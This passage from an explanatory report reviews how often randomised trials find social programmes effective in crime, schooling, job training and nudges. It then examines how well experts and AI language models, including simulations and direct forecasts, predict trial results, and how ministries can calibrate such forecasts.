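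Stevenson reports that the combined data showed no large or consistent effect on reoffending. *The Precautionary Principle*, one of several replies to the review in the magazine Vital City, disputes this reading. It says the combined analysis covered five of the trials and found that arrest reduced new victimisation by 25 per cent, although the effect on reoffending was not significant. Vital City's *Causal Research* counts the repeat trials as a success because they produced information that could improve policy. Its only criticism is that they came after the laws.

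Experts found the theory behind Project HOPE, a probation scheme in Hawaii, convincing, but later trials mostly did not reproduce its early results. Under HOPE, someone who failed a drug test went to jail immediately but briefly, perhaps for a day. Behavioural economists expect people to respond more to a small, certain and immediate penalty than to a large and distant one. The first trial found big falls in drug use and time behind bars, and within a few years about 160 places had adopted the approach. Trials at five other sites then found no detectable improvement on ordinary probation. Some observers credited the original result to an unusually gifted judge. In a later trial with the same judge, participants failed fewer drug tests, but there was no difference in total arrests or days in jail.

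Summer jobs for teenagers have done better. Trials in several American cities found that they reduced young people's involvement with the criminal justice system. In Chicago, they reduced violence among participants by 43 per cent over sixteen months. But the jobs did not improve average wages or schooling afterwards.

Stevenson describes the general pattern with the image of an orange in a bowl. A programme can push the orange up the side, but it rolls back when the pushing stops, because "stabilisers" such as poor access to opportunity are still there. Reformers hope for a "cascade", in which a temporary job leads to a home, the home to independence, and so on until the person's life is different. Stevenson thinks cascades are rare, and acknowledges that these terms restate the findings more abstractly and do not explain them.

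Vital City's *The Hubris of Social Scientists* accepts the findings but argues that most new ideas fail in every field, not just in social policy. Only about one in five drugs that pass the first stage of human trials are later approved. Social problems are also much older than the average drug target, so if a cheap and powerful remedy existed, someone would probably have adopted it centuries ago. Remedies still to be discovered are likely to have modest effects.

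If stabilisers are the main obstacle, people should gain during a programme and lose the gains later, but if the good ideas are already in use, the gains should be small from the start. There are examples of both. Job Corps, a federal training programme for disadvantaged young people, raised earnings for several years before the gains disappeared. Body-worn police cameras produced no clear change in officers' use of force, even at first.

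### Schools, job training and whole federal programmes

Education has the most complete records. *Randomized Controlled Trials Commissioned by the Institute of Education Sciences Since 2002* (2013), a tally by the Coalition for Evidence-Based Policy, covers 90 programmes that the US education department's research institute had tested, including curricula, teacher training and software. Eleven had positive effects compared with what schools were already doing. Of the 77 programmes whose trials had no major flaws, seven had positive effects.

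Lortie-Forgues and Inglis (2019), in *Rigorous Large-Scale Educational RCTs are Often Uninformative*, examined 141 trials with 1.2 million pupils in England and the United States. The average effect was 0.06 standard deviations, and 23 per cent of the trials found a significant benefit. The two funders of these trials publish every result, so the average is not inflated by missing failures.

Straight Talk on Evidence, a website that reviews trials of social programmes, tallied the results of job-training trials commissioned by the US Department of Labor and reported between 1992 and 2013. About three-quarters of the programmes had weak or no positive effects. The site also reviewed all 13 large trials of entire federal programmes, such as Head Start, which provides preschool for poor children. Eleven of those programmes had no significant benefit or a small one that soon faded.

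| What the trials tested | Number | With a positive effect | Source of the count |
|---|---|---|---|
| Criminal justice programmes, over about fifty years | 122 trials | 24% | Stevenson |
| US school programmes, 2002–2013 | 90 programmes | 12% | Coalition for Evidence-Based Policy |
| School programmes in England and the US, to 2018 | 141 trials | 23% | Lortie-Forgues and Inglis |
| US job training, 1992–2013 | Not stated | About 25% | Straight Talk on Evidence |
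| Entire US federal programmes | 13 trials | 15% | Straight Talk on Evidence |

The percentages depend on how success is defined. Lortie-Forgues and Inglis found a significant benefit in 29 per cent of the American trials in their sample, more than twice the Coalition's figure for an overlapping group of trials. The Coalition used the latest follow-up and the most important outcome, and counted two significant gains of 0.05 and 0.06 standard deviations as failures. Lortie-Forgues and Inglis picked one of each trial's main outcomes at random.

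Official lists of proven programmes vary in the same way. The People Lab's *What makes research adoptable at scale* (2026) compares 14 clearinghouses, which rate programmes for policymakers, and finds that they use 22 different criteria, with each applying between two and 17. An often-quoted failure rate for social programmes in general has an even looser basis. The evaluator who supplied it told 80,000 Hours that it began as a rough estimate (*Is it fair to say that most social programmes don't work?*).

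A trial that finds no significant benefit is also not necessarily evidence that the programme failed. Lortie-Forgues and Inglis compared how well each result fitted the hypothesis that the programme had no effect and the hypothesis that it had a positive effect of a realistic size. The data clearly favoured no effect in 38 per cent of the trials and a benefit in 23 per cent. The remaining 40 per cent (the figures are rounded) were uninformative, meaning that neither hypothesis fitted at least three times better than the other. If every programme had raised scores by 0.06 SD, the trials would on average have had a 23 per cent chance of detecting the effect.

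An effect of that size might well be worth having. Pupils aged about 10 or 11 improve by roughly 0.23 SD on standard reading tests in a year, so 0.06 SD is about a quarter of a year's progress. That would be very good value from a reading scheme that cost a few pounds per pupil, but not from one that needed an extra teacher in every classroom. This difference is lost when programmes are simply counted as successes or failures.

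Larger trials would help, because the average school trial could reliably detect only effects of about 0.21 SD or more. Detecting an effect of 0.06 SD would take roughly twelve times as many schools. Sims (2020), in *Informing Better Trial Design*, agreed that 40 per cent of the trials were uninformative but argued that bigger ones were affordable. However, Sims, Anders and colleagues, including Lortie-Forgues and Inglis, found in *Experimental education research* that precision had not improved appreciably across 119 English trials published up to 2025. They now think education researchers should use trials mainly to test theories, and should often rely on cheaper non-randomised comparisons to inform decisions.

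A few programmes can also be excellent even when the average effect is near zero. Year Up, a training programme for low-income young adults, raised earnings by $7,000 to $8,000 a year over five years, according to Straight Talk on Evidence. Among the 13 federal programmes, a residential National Guard scheme for school dropouts raised earnings by 20 per cent in the third year. Straight Talk on Evidence points out that many of the other federal programmes are funds that local organisations spend in different ways, so effective local projects may be averaged together with useless or harmful ones.

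Recent results are just as uneven. The Coalition for Evidence-Based Policy (2025) reported on two pilot schemes that gave low-income adults federal grants for short job training courses. The trials showed no discernible effect on employment or earnings after three to five years. The Coalition also reported that year that a programme for college students had raised degree completion by 15 percentage points and annual earnings by 14 per cent after eight years.

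### Why published results look better than the full record

Trials published in academic journals give a much more favourable impression. In *RCTs to scale* (2022), DellaVigna and Linos examined "nudges", small changes such as a reworded letter or a reminder that leave people's options and finances almost unchanged. They compared nudge trials published in journals with all 126 trials, covering 23 million people, run by two of the largest government nudge units in the United States. The published nudges increased take-up of whatever they promoted by an average of 8.7 percentage points, compared with 1.4 points for the government ones.

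Some of the gap arises because the units tried different kinds of nudge on different problems. But DellaVigna and Linos attribute about 70 per cent of it to selective publication, which small samples make worse because their statistically significant results tend to be overestimates. They found that researchers had written up only 16 of the 126 government trials as academic papers.

The 1.4-point average is clearly above zero, which contradicts the literal form of the iron law. If a department sends a better letter to a million people, about 14,000 more will respond, for little more than the cost of redrafting it. But the outcome is usually a single action soon after the nudge, which is much easier to change than someone's career.

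Multisystemic Therapy is an intensive programme that provides therapy and practical help to young offenders and their families. The therapy's originator ran its first four trials, which all found large falls in reoffending. A later analysis of 15 trials found a small average benefit, which fell to nearly zero after the researchers adjusted for missing studies.

Failed replications may also be slow to become known. A Chicago programme that taught teenagers to slow down before reacting cut violent-crime arrests by 45 to 50 per cent, and the result was published in a leading economics journal. The effect on later groups of teenagers was close to zero, perhaps because the programme had grown and could not recruit such skilled counsellors. Stevenson found this later result reported only in the back pages of an unpublished paper on another subject.

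### Programmes that did harm

A well-meant programme can do worse than waste money, though reformers often assume otherwise. Scared Straight, for example, took young people into adult prisons to frighten them away from crime. It is easy to see why officials liked it, because the visits were cheap and anyone watching a shaken teenager leave the prison could believe that the lesson had sunk in. Stevenson cites a 2003 review in which Anthony Petrosino and colleagues examined the randomised trials and concluded that such visits probably made the children more likely to offend again.

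The Cambridge-Somerville Youth Study, an American trial that began in the 1930s, offered boys counselling and summer camps. The researchers paired similar boys and tossed a coin to decide which one in each pair would get help. The help lasted about five years on average. The criminologist Joan McCord traced the men about thirty years later and published the results in 1978. Those who had received help were more likely than the others to have committed repeated crimes and to show signs of alcoholism or serious mental illness, and those who had died tended to have died younger. Yet about two-thirds of the men who had been in the programme said it had helped them.

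Later analysis linked much of the harm to repeated stays at summer camp, where the boys may have encouraged each other's bad behaviour. This explanation is more tentative than the finding of harm, because the analysis came after the main results. The men's gratitude was probably sincere, but they could not know how their lives would have gone without the programme. Anyone judging a new social programme before it is tested should therefore allow for some chance that it does harm, even when staff and participants are enthusiastic.

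### What the record leaves out

Trials do not cover a representative sample of what governments do. Rossi joked about a "zinc law", under which only programmes that are likely to fail get evaluated. Nobody ran a rigorous test of whether social security pensions raise the incomes of retired people, because it seemed obvious that they do. It also seemed obvious that payments would give poor people more money, so the American income experiments measured the side effects that people disagreed about, such as how much less recipients would work.

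Stevenson draws a similar limit, exempting direct and mechanical effects such as food filling hungry people's stomachs. A subsidised job raises employment while the subsidy lasts, almost by definition. The discouraging results concern whether the subsidised job leads to an ordinary one, and whether that in turn reduces crime. A low base rate is therefore a reason for caution about claims that a cash payment will also transform children's schooling, but not a reason to doubt that it makes their household less poor this month.

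Laws may also belong in a separate category. *The Precautionary Principle* cites good evidence that age restrictions on driving reduce crime in the United States and Canada. The restrictions work by limiting when teenagers can be out in cars, without having to change the teenagers themselves. This fits another of Rossi's rules, the "brass law" that programmes designed to change individuals are especially likely to fail.

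The trials give little support to people who conclude that governments should stop tinkering and attempt large reforms. The trials mostly did not test large reforms, and failures among small programmes do not make a big one more likely to succeed. Stevenson acknowledges that nobody can pilot a systemic reform, and that predictions about one depend on heavily disputed theories. The 13 federal programmes were not small, either. One spent $1.8 billion on performance bonuses for teachers and principals, and pupils' test scores did not significantly improve. But most of the 13 provided services to individuals, so their results are weak evidence about the effects of changing tax law or land-use rules.

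Most officials could not choose a sweeping reform. Vital City's *Democracy of Evidence* compares public agencies to carpenters who shore up one side of a building and then another, because agencies rarely have the mandate or money for a complete rebuild. The record of limited programmes is therefore the relevant one for these officials.

### Choosing a comparison class

To turn this record into a prior, the labour minister has to decide which past programmes are similar enough to job coaching to count. Coaching can be classed as a social programme, as job training, or as a series of meetings with an adviser, and each class may have a different base rate.

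A good first step in choosing comparison trials is to match the outcome. The nudge trials are a fair guide if the ministry wants more people to attend a first appointment, but if it wants them to be in work three years later, it should look at the Labor Department's trials and at how the gains from Job Corps faded. The comparison programmes should also share the programme's mechanism, because trials of wage subsidies provide little evidence about whether advice works.

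A narrow class of programmes is more relevant but contains fewer trials. Four studies of nearly identical coaching schemes might all have found good results by luck, or because the same gifted manager ran every scheme. A sensible compromise is to start from the average result for all job training and move towards the average for coaching as the number and quality of coaching trials increase.

The ministry should use complete records where they exist, such as those of the nudge units and the two school funders, rather than averages from journals. It also needs the average and spread of effects, because the percentage of significant results depends heavily on sample size.

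The choice of reference class can matter more than the result of the next trial. Suppose a reading programme raises scores by 0.20 SD in a trial with a standard error of 0.08. A prior with a mean of 0.05, close to the average in the complete school records, and an assumed spread of 0.06 gives a posterior mean of about 0.10. Lortie-Forgues and Inglis mention a synthesis of more than 800 earlier reviews of education research that put the typical effect at 0.40. A prior with that mean and the same spread gives a posterior mean of about 0.33.

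Some programmes are better than the average for their class, as Year Up shows, and advocates usually object that theirs is one of them. But experts have often been wrong about which programmes are exceptional. Vital City's *When ‘Can’t Miss’ Programs Fail* lists several that had little or no measurable effect despite careful delivery. They include the Camden Coalition's intensive care for the heaviest users of health services, and the South Carolina expansion of Nurse-Family Partnership, which is near the top of almost every list of proven programmes. Replicated results are a better reason for optimism than reputation. Social Programs That Work gives its highest rating only to programmes with large, lasting effects in at least two trials in different places or in one large trial across many sites.

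A difference in existing services is another good reason to depart from the base rate. In the national trial of Head Start, about a third of the control group attended other preschools, so the result understates how much preschool would help children who would otherwise have none. If unemployed people in the minister's country get no help now, coaching might achieve more there than similar schemes did in places with good job centres.

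People can bias a prior by choosing the reference class that gives the answer they want, so the ministry should name its class in advance and also try other reasonable ones. The exact choice makes little difference if coaching would repay its cost with the small gains typical of job training. But if it would need gains as large as Year Up's to do so, the minister needs specific evidence that this programme can produce them.

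## How well can people and AI models predict a programme's effects?

The labour minister will probably ask people who know the field whether job coaching will do better or worse than the base rate, and may now ask an AI model too. Over roughly the past decade, researchers have collected forecasts of trial results from experts and AI models before the results came out, then checked how close the forecasts were.

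### When expert intuition deserves trust

In *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009), the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein tried to explain why professional hunches are sometimes excellent and sometimes worthless. Kahneman had spent much of his career documenting errors of intuition, while Klein had studied fire commanders and others who make good decisions in seconds. They agreed that a hunch is trustworthy only when the expert's surroundings contain reliable signs of what will happen and the expert has had enough practice and feedback to learn them.

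Nurses in newborn intensive care meet both conditions. Some could tell that a baby was developing a dangerous infection before blood tests came back positive, though at first they could not say how. Researchers questioned them about particular cases and identified the signs they were using, some of which were not yet in the medical literature. Long-range political forecasting fails the first condition. When the psychologist Philip Tetlock tracked such forecasts over many years, highly educated specialists did no better than untrained newspaper readers. Kahneman and Klein conclude that large historical developments are too complex for anyone to predict.

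Job advisers may meet both conditions when they predict who will find work, but not when they predict the effect of coaching, because they never see what would have happened without it. The feedback they do get can mislead them. Kahneman and Klein retell the story of an early twentieth-century physician who had hunches about which patients on his ward were about to develop typhoid. He checked by feeling their tongues without washing his hands between patients, so he spread the infection and made his hunches come true. An adviser who spends the most time with the keenest clients will likewise see many of them find work, even if the coaching made no difference.

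Ministers have even less chance to learn. They launch few programmes, each unlike the last, and have often changed jobs by the time any results arrive. Experience still helps with parts of the problem. Kahneman and Klein use the term "fractionated expertise" for professionals being skilled at some of their tasks and poor at others. Auditors, for instance, may judge unpaid bills well and signs of fraud badly. An adviser might know very well whether clients will turn up to weekly meetings, a step that job coaching depends on, and still have little idea how many extra jobs the meetings will produce.

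Asking experts how sure they are does not help much. According to Kahneman and Klein, people feel confident when their information forms a consistent story, even if that information is flimsy. Someone who has heard the same weak argument from three colleagues may feel surer than someone who has read one good trial.

### Forecasting a simple experiment

In the best-known direct test of experts' forecasts, *Predicting Experimental Results*, DellaVigna and Pope (2016) had nearly 10,000 online workers press two keys alternately for ten minutes under 18 different conditions. Some conditions offered money for a higher score, while others relied on psychological motives, such as comparison with other workers. About 550 people took part in each condition, which made the results precise. DellaVigna and Pope showed academic economists and psychologists the results of three payment conditions and asked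 them to predict the average score in the other 15. Of the 314 experts they contacted, 208 gave a full set of forecasts.

As a group, the experts predicted well. Their average forecast had a correlation of 0.77 with the actual scores, where 1 would mean that the two rose and fell together perfectly. The average forecast missed the true score by 5 per cent of the average score, compared with 8 per cent for individual experts, and was more accurate than 96 per cent of them. Averaging the forecasts of only five experts greatly improved accuracy.

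Stronger credentials did not make the experts more accurate. Full professors were, if anything, less accurate than assistant professors. Experts with more citations were less accurate than those with fewer, although the experts had expected highly cited colleagues to do better. Neither having written a paper on the motive in question nor having experience with online workers helped. Doctoral students were at least as accurate as the professors.

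DellaVigna and Pope also asked undergraduates, business students and other online workers to make predictions. These groups made larger errors than the experts, with the online workers doing worst. But they were just as good at ranking the 15 conditions from least to most effective. The online workers' average ranking had a correlation of 0.95 with the true order, compared with 0.83 for the experts.

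People who predicted the result of one experimental condition accurately tended to predict the others accurately too. DellaVigna and Pope used this, along with measures of effort and confidence, to select the most promising fifth of undergraduates and doctoral students. This group then outperformed the typical expert by 15 per cent on conditions that had not been used to select them.

The effects of social programmes are harder to forecast than the results of this experiment. The experts had three results to calibrate their guesses, and they were predicting effort over the next ten minutes. Someone forecasting the effect of job coaching has to predict employment a year or more later, in a labour market that may have changed by then.

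### Why a good ranking can come with inflated numbers

The online workers could rank the conditions well and still get the scores wrong, because a ranking depends only on the order of the forecasts, not their size. Suppose that four programmes raise employment by 0, 1, 2 and 5 percentage points, and that the average forecasts are 3, 5, 7 and 13 points. The ranking is perfect, and so is the correlation, because every forecast is twice the true effect plus 3. A minister who wants the best of the four will choose correctly. But if that programme must raise employment by 10 points to repay its cost, a minister who relies on the forecast of 13 will fund it even though it achieves only 5.

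Averaging more forecasts does not solve the problem. It removes errors that differ from person to person, since some people guess too high and others too low, but it leaves any error that everyone shares. If the shared error is b and the variance of individual errors around it is v, the average of n independent forecasters has an expected squared error of:

b² + v/n

With more forecasters, the second term shrinks towards zero and the first stays the same.

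The shared error can be large, as Bowen (2022), in *Simple models predict behavior at least as well as behavioral scientists*, found after collecting the forecasts of 640 behavioural scientists from five earlier studies. One of the five was DellaVigna and Pope's. In the other four, the forecasters were too optimistic on average:

| What they forecast | Forecasters | Average forecast | Average result |
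|---|---|---|---|
| 53 nudges to make gym members exercise more | 90 practitioners | 2.5 extra visits a week | About one extra visit every six weeks |
| 22 kinds of text message promoting flu vaccination | 24 academics | 4.5 more people vaccinated per 100 | 2.1 more per 100 |
| 14 trials by American government nudge units | 237 academics and practitioners | 5.0 points more take-up | 1.6 points |
| Repeats of 44 published psychology studies | 76 psychologists | 54% would succeed | 32% |

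Bowen compared these forecasts with very simple rules. In the first three studies, predicting that every nudge would have no effect was significantly more accurate than the scientists' forecasts. In the last, giving every study a 50 per cent chance of success beat the psychologists' forecasts. For DellaVigna and Pope's experiment, Bowen ignored psychology and drew straight lines between the three payment results that the economists had seen. This did at least as well as the economists, who overestimated the influence of every psychological factor. For example, they expected a two-week delay in payment to lower the score by 71 points, but the delay lowered it by 25.

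Bowen scored each scientist separately, which is harsher than scoring their average forecast. In the vaccination study, the scientists' squared errors averaged about 64, compared with 4.8 for the rule of predicting no effect. Their shared overestimate of 2.4 accounts for only about 6 of the 64, and most of the rest was probably individual noise. By the formula above, the average forecast of 24 such scientists would have an expected squared error of about 8, and adding more forecasters could reduce it only to about 6. Averaging would therefore have removed most, but not all, of the scientists' disadvantage. These figures are rough because the study had few forecasters and some of them made wild guesses.

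The rule of predicting no effect beat the forecasts because zero was closer to the truth than most of them, even though the messages did persuade people to get vaccinated. A forecaster who used a base rate would have done better than both. The average gain in the complete record of government nudges that DellaVigna and Linos compiled was 1.4 points, and predicting that gain for every message would have given a squared error of about 0.9.

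Bowen suggests that people are too optimistic because they think about the message or coaching session and forget everything else that determines whether someone goes to the gym or finds a job, such as work schedules, health and the weather. Selective publication may also contribute, since scientists who rely on journals will have read mostly about nudges with unusually large effects.

Experience running trials may make forecasts slightly more accurate. Among those who forecast the government nudges, people who had run more than five trials overestimated the effects by 2.2 points. This was 1.4 points less than people who had never run one, although the difference could be due to chance. Nudge trials give quick, clear results, so the people who run them come closer than most policymakers to meeting Kahneman and Klein's conditions.

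### A hundred projects and one failure

*Forecasting Social Science* (DellaVigna and Vivalt, 2025) reports a much broader test. It covers all 100 projects posted from 2020 to 2024 on the Social Science Prediction Platform, a website where researchers post studies and ask people to forecast the findings. The projects attracted 53,298 forecasts, and results were available for 66 of the projects. On average, people overestimated the effects, but the average forecast was a good guide to which effects would be larger. Academics were slightly more accurate than other people, but expertise in the particular field did not improve accuracy.

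People who were more confident in their forecasts were less accurate. DellaVigna and Pope had found a weak relationship in the opposite direction, mostly among non-experts. Vivalt (2025) attributed the newer result to a group of persistently overconfident forecasters, whom the platform could identify because it followed the same people across studies. A minister who relies on the most confident adviser may therefore be relying on one of the worst forecasters. The best forecasters can also be identified over time, because those who did well on one study tended to do well on others. A paid panel of regular forecasters was also more accurate than other users.

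A trial in Pakistan shows how badly a group of experts can predict a programme's effects. Provincial politicians sent voters recorded phone messages, some of which asked for their views, and researchers measured whether voters came to think better of the politicians and the government. The messages had no detectable effect. Beforehand, 280 academics, graduate students and policy researchers had forecast the results, and their average forecasts were often more than five times as large as the measured effects. They also misjudged simpler matters. They expected about half of households to answer the phone, which was about 25 percentage points too low, and about half of those to answer the question, which was about 25 points too high.

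The forecasters then learned that a pilot of the same scheme had found no effect. Those who had claimed no expertise in the subject lowered their forecasts, as they should have, but the self-described experts barely changed theirs. Vivalt and Coville found a similar but less extreme reluctance to accept bad news among policymakers.

A ministry that keeps records of its past forecasts and their results can correct for optimism. In the government nudge trials, the effects were about a third of what people had forecast. If a ministry's experts predict, on average, that coaching will raise employment by 9 percentage points, and their past forecasts were also about three times too high, the ministry should expect about 3 points. The ratio for nudges may not apply to coaching, so past forecasts for job programmes would be a better basis for the correction. DellaVigna and Vivalt recommend shrinking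 forecasts in this way and giving more weight to forecasters with good records.

### Simulating the people in an experiment

Large language models are AI systems trained on vast amounts of text, including a good deal of published social science. Researchers use them to forecast experiments in two main ways. One is to ask the model to answer as each of many imaginary participants would, with and without the treatment, and compare the answers. The other is to describe the trial to the model and ask it to predict the effect.

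AI models had an early success in predicting the results of a study of emotions, gender and social perceptions. Lippert, Dreber and colleagues (2024), in *Can large language models help predict results*, found that the combined forecasts of GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, had a correlation of 0.89 with the results. The correlation was 0.87 for 119 human experts and only 0.07 for GPT-3.5, an older model.

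In *Large Language Models Can Predict the Results of Social Science Experiments*, Ashokkumar, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) applied the first method on a far larger scale. They gathered 70 survey experiments on representative samples of Americans, with 119,330 participants and 469 effects, and had GPT-4 simulate the participants. Its predictions were strongly correlated with the real effects and about as accurate as pooled human forecasts. This was also true for studies that were not yet public when the model's training data ended, so the model was not just remembering results. In a second collection of 15 "megastudies", each of which tests many treatments at once, the correlations were lower but similar to those of pooled expert forecasts.

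Like the human forecasters, GPT-4 systematically overestimated the effects. Shao, Rezaei and Kamali (2026), in *What Does Matching a Human Intervention Effect Establish?*, reanalysed 156 of the comparisons to calculate how much this mattered. The predictions had a correlation of 0.81 with the actual effects, but only 10 per cent less squared error than a forecast of zero for everything. When Shao and colleagues rescaled the predictions for each study by a factor estimated from the other studies, the squared error was 66 per cent lower than that of the zero forecast. GPT-4's predictions therefore contained a lot of information about which treatments worked best, but users had to shrink them to get useful estimates of the size of the effects.

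The same reanalysis shows a problem with a common test of such simulations, which counts a simulated effect as a success if it is statistically close to the human one. Shao and colleagues required the difference between the two effects to be reliably smaller than 0.20 SD, and GPT-4 passed on 58 of the 156 comparisons. But on 42 of those 58, a forecast of zero also passed, because the human effect was small. The other 16, where a forecast of zero failed, are better evidence for GPT-4, because a simulation that ignored the treatments would have passed on only one or two such comparisons.

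Other critics have questioned whether language models that give realistic answers also predict effects accurately. Li and Ji (2026), in *Statistical realism is not evidence that LLMs can estimate treatment effects*, used an experiment in which 59,508 people in 62 countries had received either one of 11 messages about climate change or no message. Three small, older language models simulated every participant. Their predictions of individual answers, on a scale of 0 to 100, were off by about 25 points on average, which was nearly as accurate as simple statistical models fitted to real answers, which were off by about 23. When predicting the effects of the messages, the language models were off by about 9 points and the statistical models by about 4.

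Making the simulated people more realistic could even make the estimated effects less accurate. Li and Ji chose the instructions that best reproduced the answers of people who had seen no message, which is all a researcher could do before running a trial. With those instructions, the error in the estimated effects went up in eight of nine tests.

The largest errors were about what people do. Belief in climate change had a correlation of only 0.11 with environmental action in the human data, but between 0.39 and 0.75 in the simulated data, depending on the instructions. The models seem to have greatly overestimated how much people act on their opinions. This is a serious weakness for social policy, because a minister needs to know whether people will take jobs more than whether they approve of working.

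Newer models can instead underestimate effects. Shao and colleagues used Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5.5 to simulate two experiments that told people how many others supported action on climate change. The real participants changed their beliefs about other people by 0.35 standard deviations, but the simulated participants changed theirs by only 0.07. The correction that suited GPT-4 would have made this error worse, so each model needs its own calibration.

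Simulations also seem to predict differences between groups less well than overall effects. *The AI interviewer*, a paper on AI-run interviews, cites a replication of 154 psychology experiments in which GPT-4 reproduced 76 per cent of the main effects but only 47 per cent of the interactions. In an interaction, the effect of one thing depends on another, as it would if coaching worked better for older people.

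A model's accuracy also depends on what it is predicting. In *How Well Do LLMs Predict Human Behavior?*, Gao, Han and Liang (2026) estimated how much real data an ordinary statistical method would need to match a language model's predictions about Americans in a long-running household survey. The method needed data from about 600 people to match the model on home ownership, but only about 20 to match it on hourly wages. These were predictions of people's circumstances, not of a programme's effects, but a model whose wage predictions can be matched with so little data may not be much help in simulating who gains from job training.

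AI models do not reliably imitate particular people. Gupta (2026), in *AI agents not ready to replace humans in behavioral research*, reports on a study in which "digital twins", models set up to mimic specific individuals, failed to reproduce those individuals' views. *Using large language models as a source of human behavioral data* concludes that replacing participants with simulations sometimes works but is unreliable.

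A more modest use of AI models is to help choose what to test. Zhu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Using Language Models to Predict Group Experiment Results*, simulated groups of people discussing foreign-policy decisions. The simulated effects had the same direction as the human ones in five of six comparisons, though their size was sometimes wrong. Zhu and colleagues recommend using such simulations to find treatments worth testing on people. They also found that adding the simulated answers to a biased human sample sometimes improved the estimate.

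### Asking a model for the effect directly

The strongest results so far come from the second method. Vivalt (2026), in *Can Artificial Intelligence Forecast Treatment Effects in Economics?*, gave language models the plans that economists had registered before running their studies. One model wrote questions from the plans without seeing any results, and another checked them. A typical question was how much a pricing scheme would change the share of an online shop's visitors who bought something. The forecasting models gave a best estimate and a range for each effect, and Vivalt compared these forecasts with the results in papers that came out in 2026.

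The best model, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, answered 862 questions from 21 papers. Half of its forecasts were within 0.053 SD of the reported effect. Forecasting the average effect in the other papers would have given a median error of 0.082 SD. For an older collection of development studies, Vivalt predicted each result from other studies of the same programme and outcome, with a median error of 0.093 SD. That collection covers different programmes, so the comparison shows only that the AI forecasts' errors are small by the standards of the field.

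Even a perfect forecast of the true effect would differ from a trial's estimate, because the estimate includes chance error. Vivalt therefore also calculated squared errors with the chance error removed, for the 538 questions where this was possible. Dividing 4 by a forecast's corrected squared error gives the size of an equally accurate trial, because the squared standard error of a simple trial with two equal groups is about 4 divided by the number of participants.

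| Forecast | Mean squared error | With chance error removed | Size of an equally accurate trial |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 0.021 | 0.015 | About 280 people |
| Average effect in the other papers | 0.035 | 0.032 | About 120 people |
| No effect | 0.040 | 0.038 | About 100 people |

By this measure, a ministry learns as much from an AI forecast costing a few dollars as from a small trial. Suppose GPT-6 Astra predicts that job coaching will raise earnings by 0.10 SD, and a pilot with 280 people then finds a gain of 0.30 SD. If the pilot is like the trials in Vivalt's sample, the ministry should give the two estimates about equal weight and expect a gain of about 0.20 SD.

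The trial sizes reflect average accuracy across easy and hard cases. Very large errors on a few papers account for much of the squared error, so a typical forecast is better than the table suggests and an occasional one is far worse. Leaving out any single paper changes GPT-6 Astra's score only slightly, to between 0.018 and 0.022.

### Could the models have known the answers?

A model with access to a study's results would appear to forecast them well, so Vivalt gave each model only papers whose results first became public after its knowledge cutoff. For GPT-6 Astra, the cutoff was 30 April 2026, so it received papers from May onwards. Vivalt also searched conference talks, abstracts, authors' websites and news reports for earlier disclosures, and excluded any paper whose results had already appeared. The models had no internet access while they forecast.

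Vivalt also asked the models whether they recalled any of the results. They reported recalling none from the papers in the sample, but they did recognise results from some papers that Vivalt had already excluded. This makes their answers about the sampled papers more credible.

Finally, Vivalt checked whether a few leaked results could explain the models' accuracy. If so, the models would have been unusually accurate on those papers but not on the others. Vivalt removed the most accurately forecast papers one at a time, up to about half the sample, and the models still beat the average of the other papers every time. Some leaks may have gone undetected, but they would have to be very widespread to explain the results.

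### How good were the stated ranges?

For each question, the models gave a range that was meant to contain the reported effect 80 per cent of the time. The ranges from five of the six models did so 75 to 83 per cent of the time, which is consistent with the target. Those from GPT-5.1, the weakest forecaster, did so 65 per cent of the time. Errors also tended to be larger when the ranges were wider. A minister can therefore treat a model's uncertainty as useful information. DellaVigna and Vivalt could not conclude the same about human confidence.

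GPT-6 Astra's estimates also needed little shrinking. When it predicted that one effect would be 0.10 SD larger than another, the reported effect was on average 0.086 SD larger. Simulating participants with GPT-4 had exaggerated effects far more, but that was a different method, tested on different experiments. More capable models generally forecast better in Vivalt's tests, and the biggest improvement was between GPT-5.1 and its successors.

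### Where the forecasts may not carry over

The questions came from an unusual set of studies. Of the 39 papers Vivalt started with, 37 reported randomised experiments, and all had detailed public plans. The models tended to do better when the plan was longer. Vivalt takes this as a reason for researchers to write fuller plans, but studies with long plans may also be easier to forecast. An official with a one-page proposal for job coaching should expect larger errors, at least until someone decides who will be eligible, what the advisers will do and how the ministry will measure success.

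The plans yielded 14,103 questions, but most had no clear counterpart in the finished papers, and only 1,459 passed every check. The 862 that GPT-6 Astra answered come from just 21 papers, and they aren't independent tests, because a model that predicts one outcome of a trial correctly will probably predict the others correctly too. A later batch of 21 papers could give a noticeably different score.

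Vivalt compared the models with simple rules but did not ask people to forecast the same trials. According to a Forecasting Research Institute report that Vivalt cites, by July 2026 AI models had probably caught up with the best human forecasters on questions about world events. Human experts often do worse than simple rules in Bowen's comparison, so it would be surprising if a typical official could match GPT-6 Astra on trials like these.

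The errors are small compared with the full range of possible effects, but not compared with the effects social programmes usually have. The average school programme in the complete British and American records raised scores by 0.06 SD, barely more than GPT-6 Astra's median error. A forecast of 0.06 SD is therefore little help in deciding whether to fund a reading scheme that must raise scores by 0.05 SD to be worth its cost, but it is a strong reason not to fund an expensive scheme that needs a gain of 0.40 SD.

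### Armchair reasoning or a summary of past evidence?

An AI forecast is armchair reasoning in that nobody has studied the programme. But unlike someone's theory about unemployment, it draws on a written record that includes thousands of earlier studies. In *Finetuning LLMs for Human Behavior Prediction in Social Science Experiments*, Kolluri, Wu and colleagues gave language models further training on 2.9 million answers from people in 210 past experiments. The models became better at predicting experiments they had never seen, so at least part of their skill comes from past evidence.

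GPT-6 Astra's forecasts were much more accurate than the average effect in the other papers, so the model must have used details of each plan to predict which effects would be larger. An analyst does something similar when choosing a comparison class and then adjusting for how the programme differs from it. The analyst can list the past trials and defend each adjustment, but nobody can yet list the studies behind a particular AI forecast, so a minister has to trust it on the basis of past accuracy.

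A ministry that combines an AI forecast with other evidence may count some of that evidence twice. Suppose it has averaged the results of ten trials of job coaching and then asks a model for a forecast. The model's training data probably included reports of the same ten trials, so treating the forecast as independent confirmation would make the ministry too confident. It would be safer to give the model the ten results and ask for a single forecast that takes them into account. If a new trial's results were not available to the model, the ministry can use them to update that forecast with Bayes' rule in the usual way.

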